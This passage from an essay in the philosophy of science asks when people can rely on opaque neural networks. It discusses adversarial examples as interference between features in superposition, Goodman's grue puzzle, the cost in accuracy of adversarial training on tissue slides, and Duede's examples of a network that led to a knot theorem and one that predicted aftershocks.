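Part of such a theory now exists. A network often has to represent more features than it has numbers to store them in. One common network, ResNet-18, sorts images into 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, for instance. It manages this by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. If each feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading for feature j is

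aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from the other features. This interference stays small for ordinary images because they activate few features at once. But suppose "truck" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and someone alters a picture of a frog so that each of those features rises by 0.1. Each change raises the reading for "truck" by only 0.01, but together they raise it by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

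In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between their features. The attacks that a program found matched it closely, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random changes score 0. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on larger image classifiers also had the predicted structure.

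Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, apply this idea to the mislabelled images. They suggest that the alterations slightly activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves, and that a new network can learn from these. If so, the invisible pattern would depend on real regularities in the images, but people would not find it by studying the objects pictured, because it would be an artefact of how networks store what they have learned.

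The evidence for this is incomplete. In small networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features made a network easier to fool and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a realistic network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the original theory to explain that effect, arguing that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Stevinson and colleagues regard their account as adding to explanations based on the data, and the two are compatible.

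One way to look for artefacts without such a theory is to apply several different methods to the same data. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to come from any one method. By this standard, the results of Li and colleagues count against non-robust features. However, the test can reject real patterns. For example, some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot, and these contrasts are real even if every method that relies on human eyes misses them.

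### Green, grue and the patterns people notice

People tend to trust the patterns they can recognise. Buckner connects the question of whether this trust is justified to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain time t or blue after it. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green is therefore equally good evidence that all emeralds are grue, but the two claims lead to different predictions about tomorrow.

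Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only because we start with "green" and "blue". If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would find "green" artificial. He concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it successfully in predictions, which might be an accident of history.

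Testing before t cannot separate the two hypotheses, just as Oh and Jin argued that models with identical records cannot be told apart by those records. Non-robust features raise the same problem in practice. They improved the network's score on familiar tissue slides, and the fragility of that advantage became apparent only on the degraded slides. The blurred images were like emeralds examined after t, when the two hypotheses predict different colours.

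The philosopher W. V. Quine offered a reason to trust patterns that seem natural to us, such as "green". Evolution shaped our senses to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so these patterns have a record of success. This gives a hospital some reason to prefer a network that uses shadows over one that uses textures people cannot see. But the reason is weaker for reading tissue slides or predicting how proteins fold, because our ancestors' survival did not depend on these tasks.

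Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever concepts worked best. Buckner therefore thinks that a follower of Quine should accept patterns that people cannot recognise if they lead to better prediction and control. Networks have beaten people at Go and greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes, and both successes may depend on patterns, spread over a whole board or molecule, that people cannot take in. However, an explanation based on such patterns might never give anyone a sense of understanding.

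### Relying on a pattern that nobody understands

If a hospital used adversarial training on the network that scored 88.55% on tissue slides, the network would depend less on patterns people cannot see, but its score on familiar slides would fall to 76.08%. Durán and Formanek hold that a reliable record is enough, so on their view it would be hard to defend giving up twelve points of accuracy just to have patterns that people can recognise. There would be more wrong diagnoses, and patients would gain nothing from a doctor being able to recognise the patterns behind them.

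The record can also show when to stop relying on the network. Based on the published scores, ordinary training gives better results overall when fewer than about 37% of the slides, or about 24% of the retina scans, are degraded. A hospital can count its blurred images without understanding the network. But this works only for changes that someone has tested, and nobody has compared the two networks on slides from another laboratory.

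Creel's case for transparency is strongest here, because she argues for it partly on the grounds that it helps people detect artefacts. Someone who knows how the sum of waves works can predict an overshoot after every jump, including jumps nobody has seen yet. A tester who knows only the outputs has to discover each failure separately. Similarly, someone who understood how a network uses an invisible texture might be able to predict which scanners would disturb the texture.

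But outside tests can do part of this work. Without interpreting any weights, Mouton and colleagues found that the extra accuracy was fragile, and Crawford and colleagues separated shared patterns from individual faults by comparing copies. Theories of superposition may eventually provide the understanding Creel wants, but so far they only explain why networks in general are easy to fool and can't be used to predict which slides a particular hospital's network will misread.

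The philosopher Emily Sullivan puts less weight on how a model works and more on the evidence that links it to its subject. As Oh and Jin describe her view, a network can be scientifically useful without resembling what it models, much as deliberately simplified models are, if other evidence connects the two. A doctor who learns that a network responds to a shadow on the lung can draw on extensive research about what such shadows mean. No comparable research exists on a texture that nobody can describe, though researchers could begin by checking whether it is related to laboratory measurements of the same tissue.

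Sullivan also distinguishes explanations of how something could work from those of how it actually works. A network may supply the first kind. According to Oh and Jin, even this requires outside evidence, because a description of the network alone does not show which features matter to the phenomenon and which are artefacts of the training data.

### A network that led to a theorem

Duede avoids much of the problem by asking what a network's output is for. If the output is itself the finding, as in a diagnosis, someone has to justify it. He thinks opacity is then a serious obstacle, because in most disciplines a model's past success is not enough to justify its output. But an output may only suggest where to look. Philosophers have long separated the "context of discovery", in which people come up with an idea, from the "context of justification", in which they defend it. An idea from a black-box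 model, like an idea from a dream, can become a theorem if someone proves it.

His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from geometry, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Others come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know how. They investigated as follows:

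1. They collected the geometric invariants and the signature of many knots.
2. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% by chance, so some connection was very likely.
3. They measured how strongly each invariant affected the network's loss, averaged over the training examples. Three numbers stood out. They were the real and imaginary parts of a quantity called the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ.
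4. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.
5. They constructed unusual knots to test the conjecture, and some of them violated it.
6. They corrected the conjecture and proved it.

The theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K (one whose surrounding space has a certain kind of curved geometry),

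| 2σ(K) − slope(K) | ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius, which measures the room around the tightest point of that space. The signature is therefore about half the slope, within a margin that depends on the knot's geometry. For example, if the slope is 20 and the right-hand side is 4, the signature must lie between 8 and 12.

The proof does not use the network, so it would be just as valid if the 78% had been a fluke or if the network had relied on a coincidence in the collected knots. The failure of the first conjecture shows why the network's success could not have replaced a proof.

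Duede argues that in step 3 the mathematicians only measured the effect of the inputs, whose meaning they already knew, and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This seems to answer the objection that they looked inside the network, since the measurement is a very small counterfactual edit to each invariant and doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's internals.

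The known inputs also limit how far the example applies. Once the mathematicians knew which three numbers mattered, they could reason about them, but a pathologist would learn very little from a list of the most important pixels in a tissue slide if the pattern in them means nothing to people.

In Duede's other example, which is closer to this situation, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Without interpreting the network, researchers compared its map of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that earlier theory had not used, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, although none was among its inputs. So a network's outputs can sometimes lead people to a pattern they understand, even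 if they cannot read it from the network itself. Geophysicists still need independent evidence that these quantities govern aftershocks.

A hospital could follow Duede's advice by using its network only to choose which patients get a further test. The test would then justify each diagnosis, and it would not matter why the network had chosen those patients. But the patients the network did not choose would get no further test, so for them the hospital would still depend on the network's track record.
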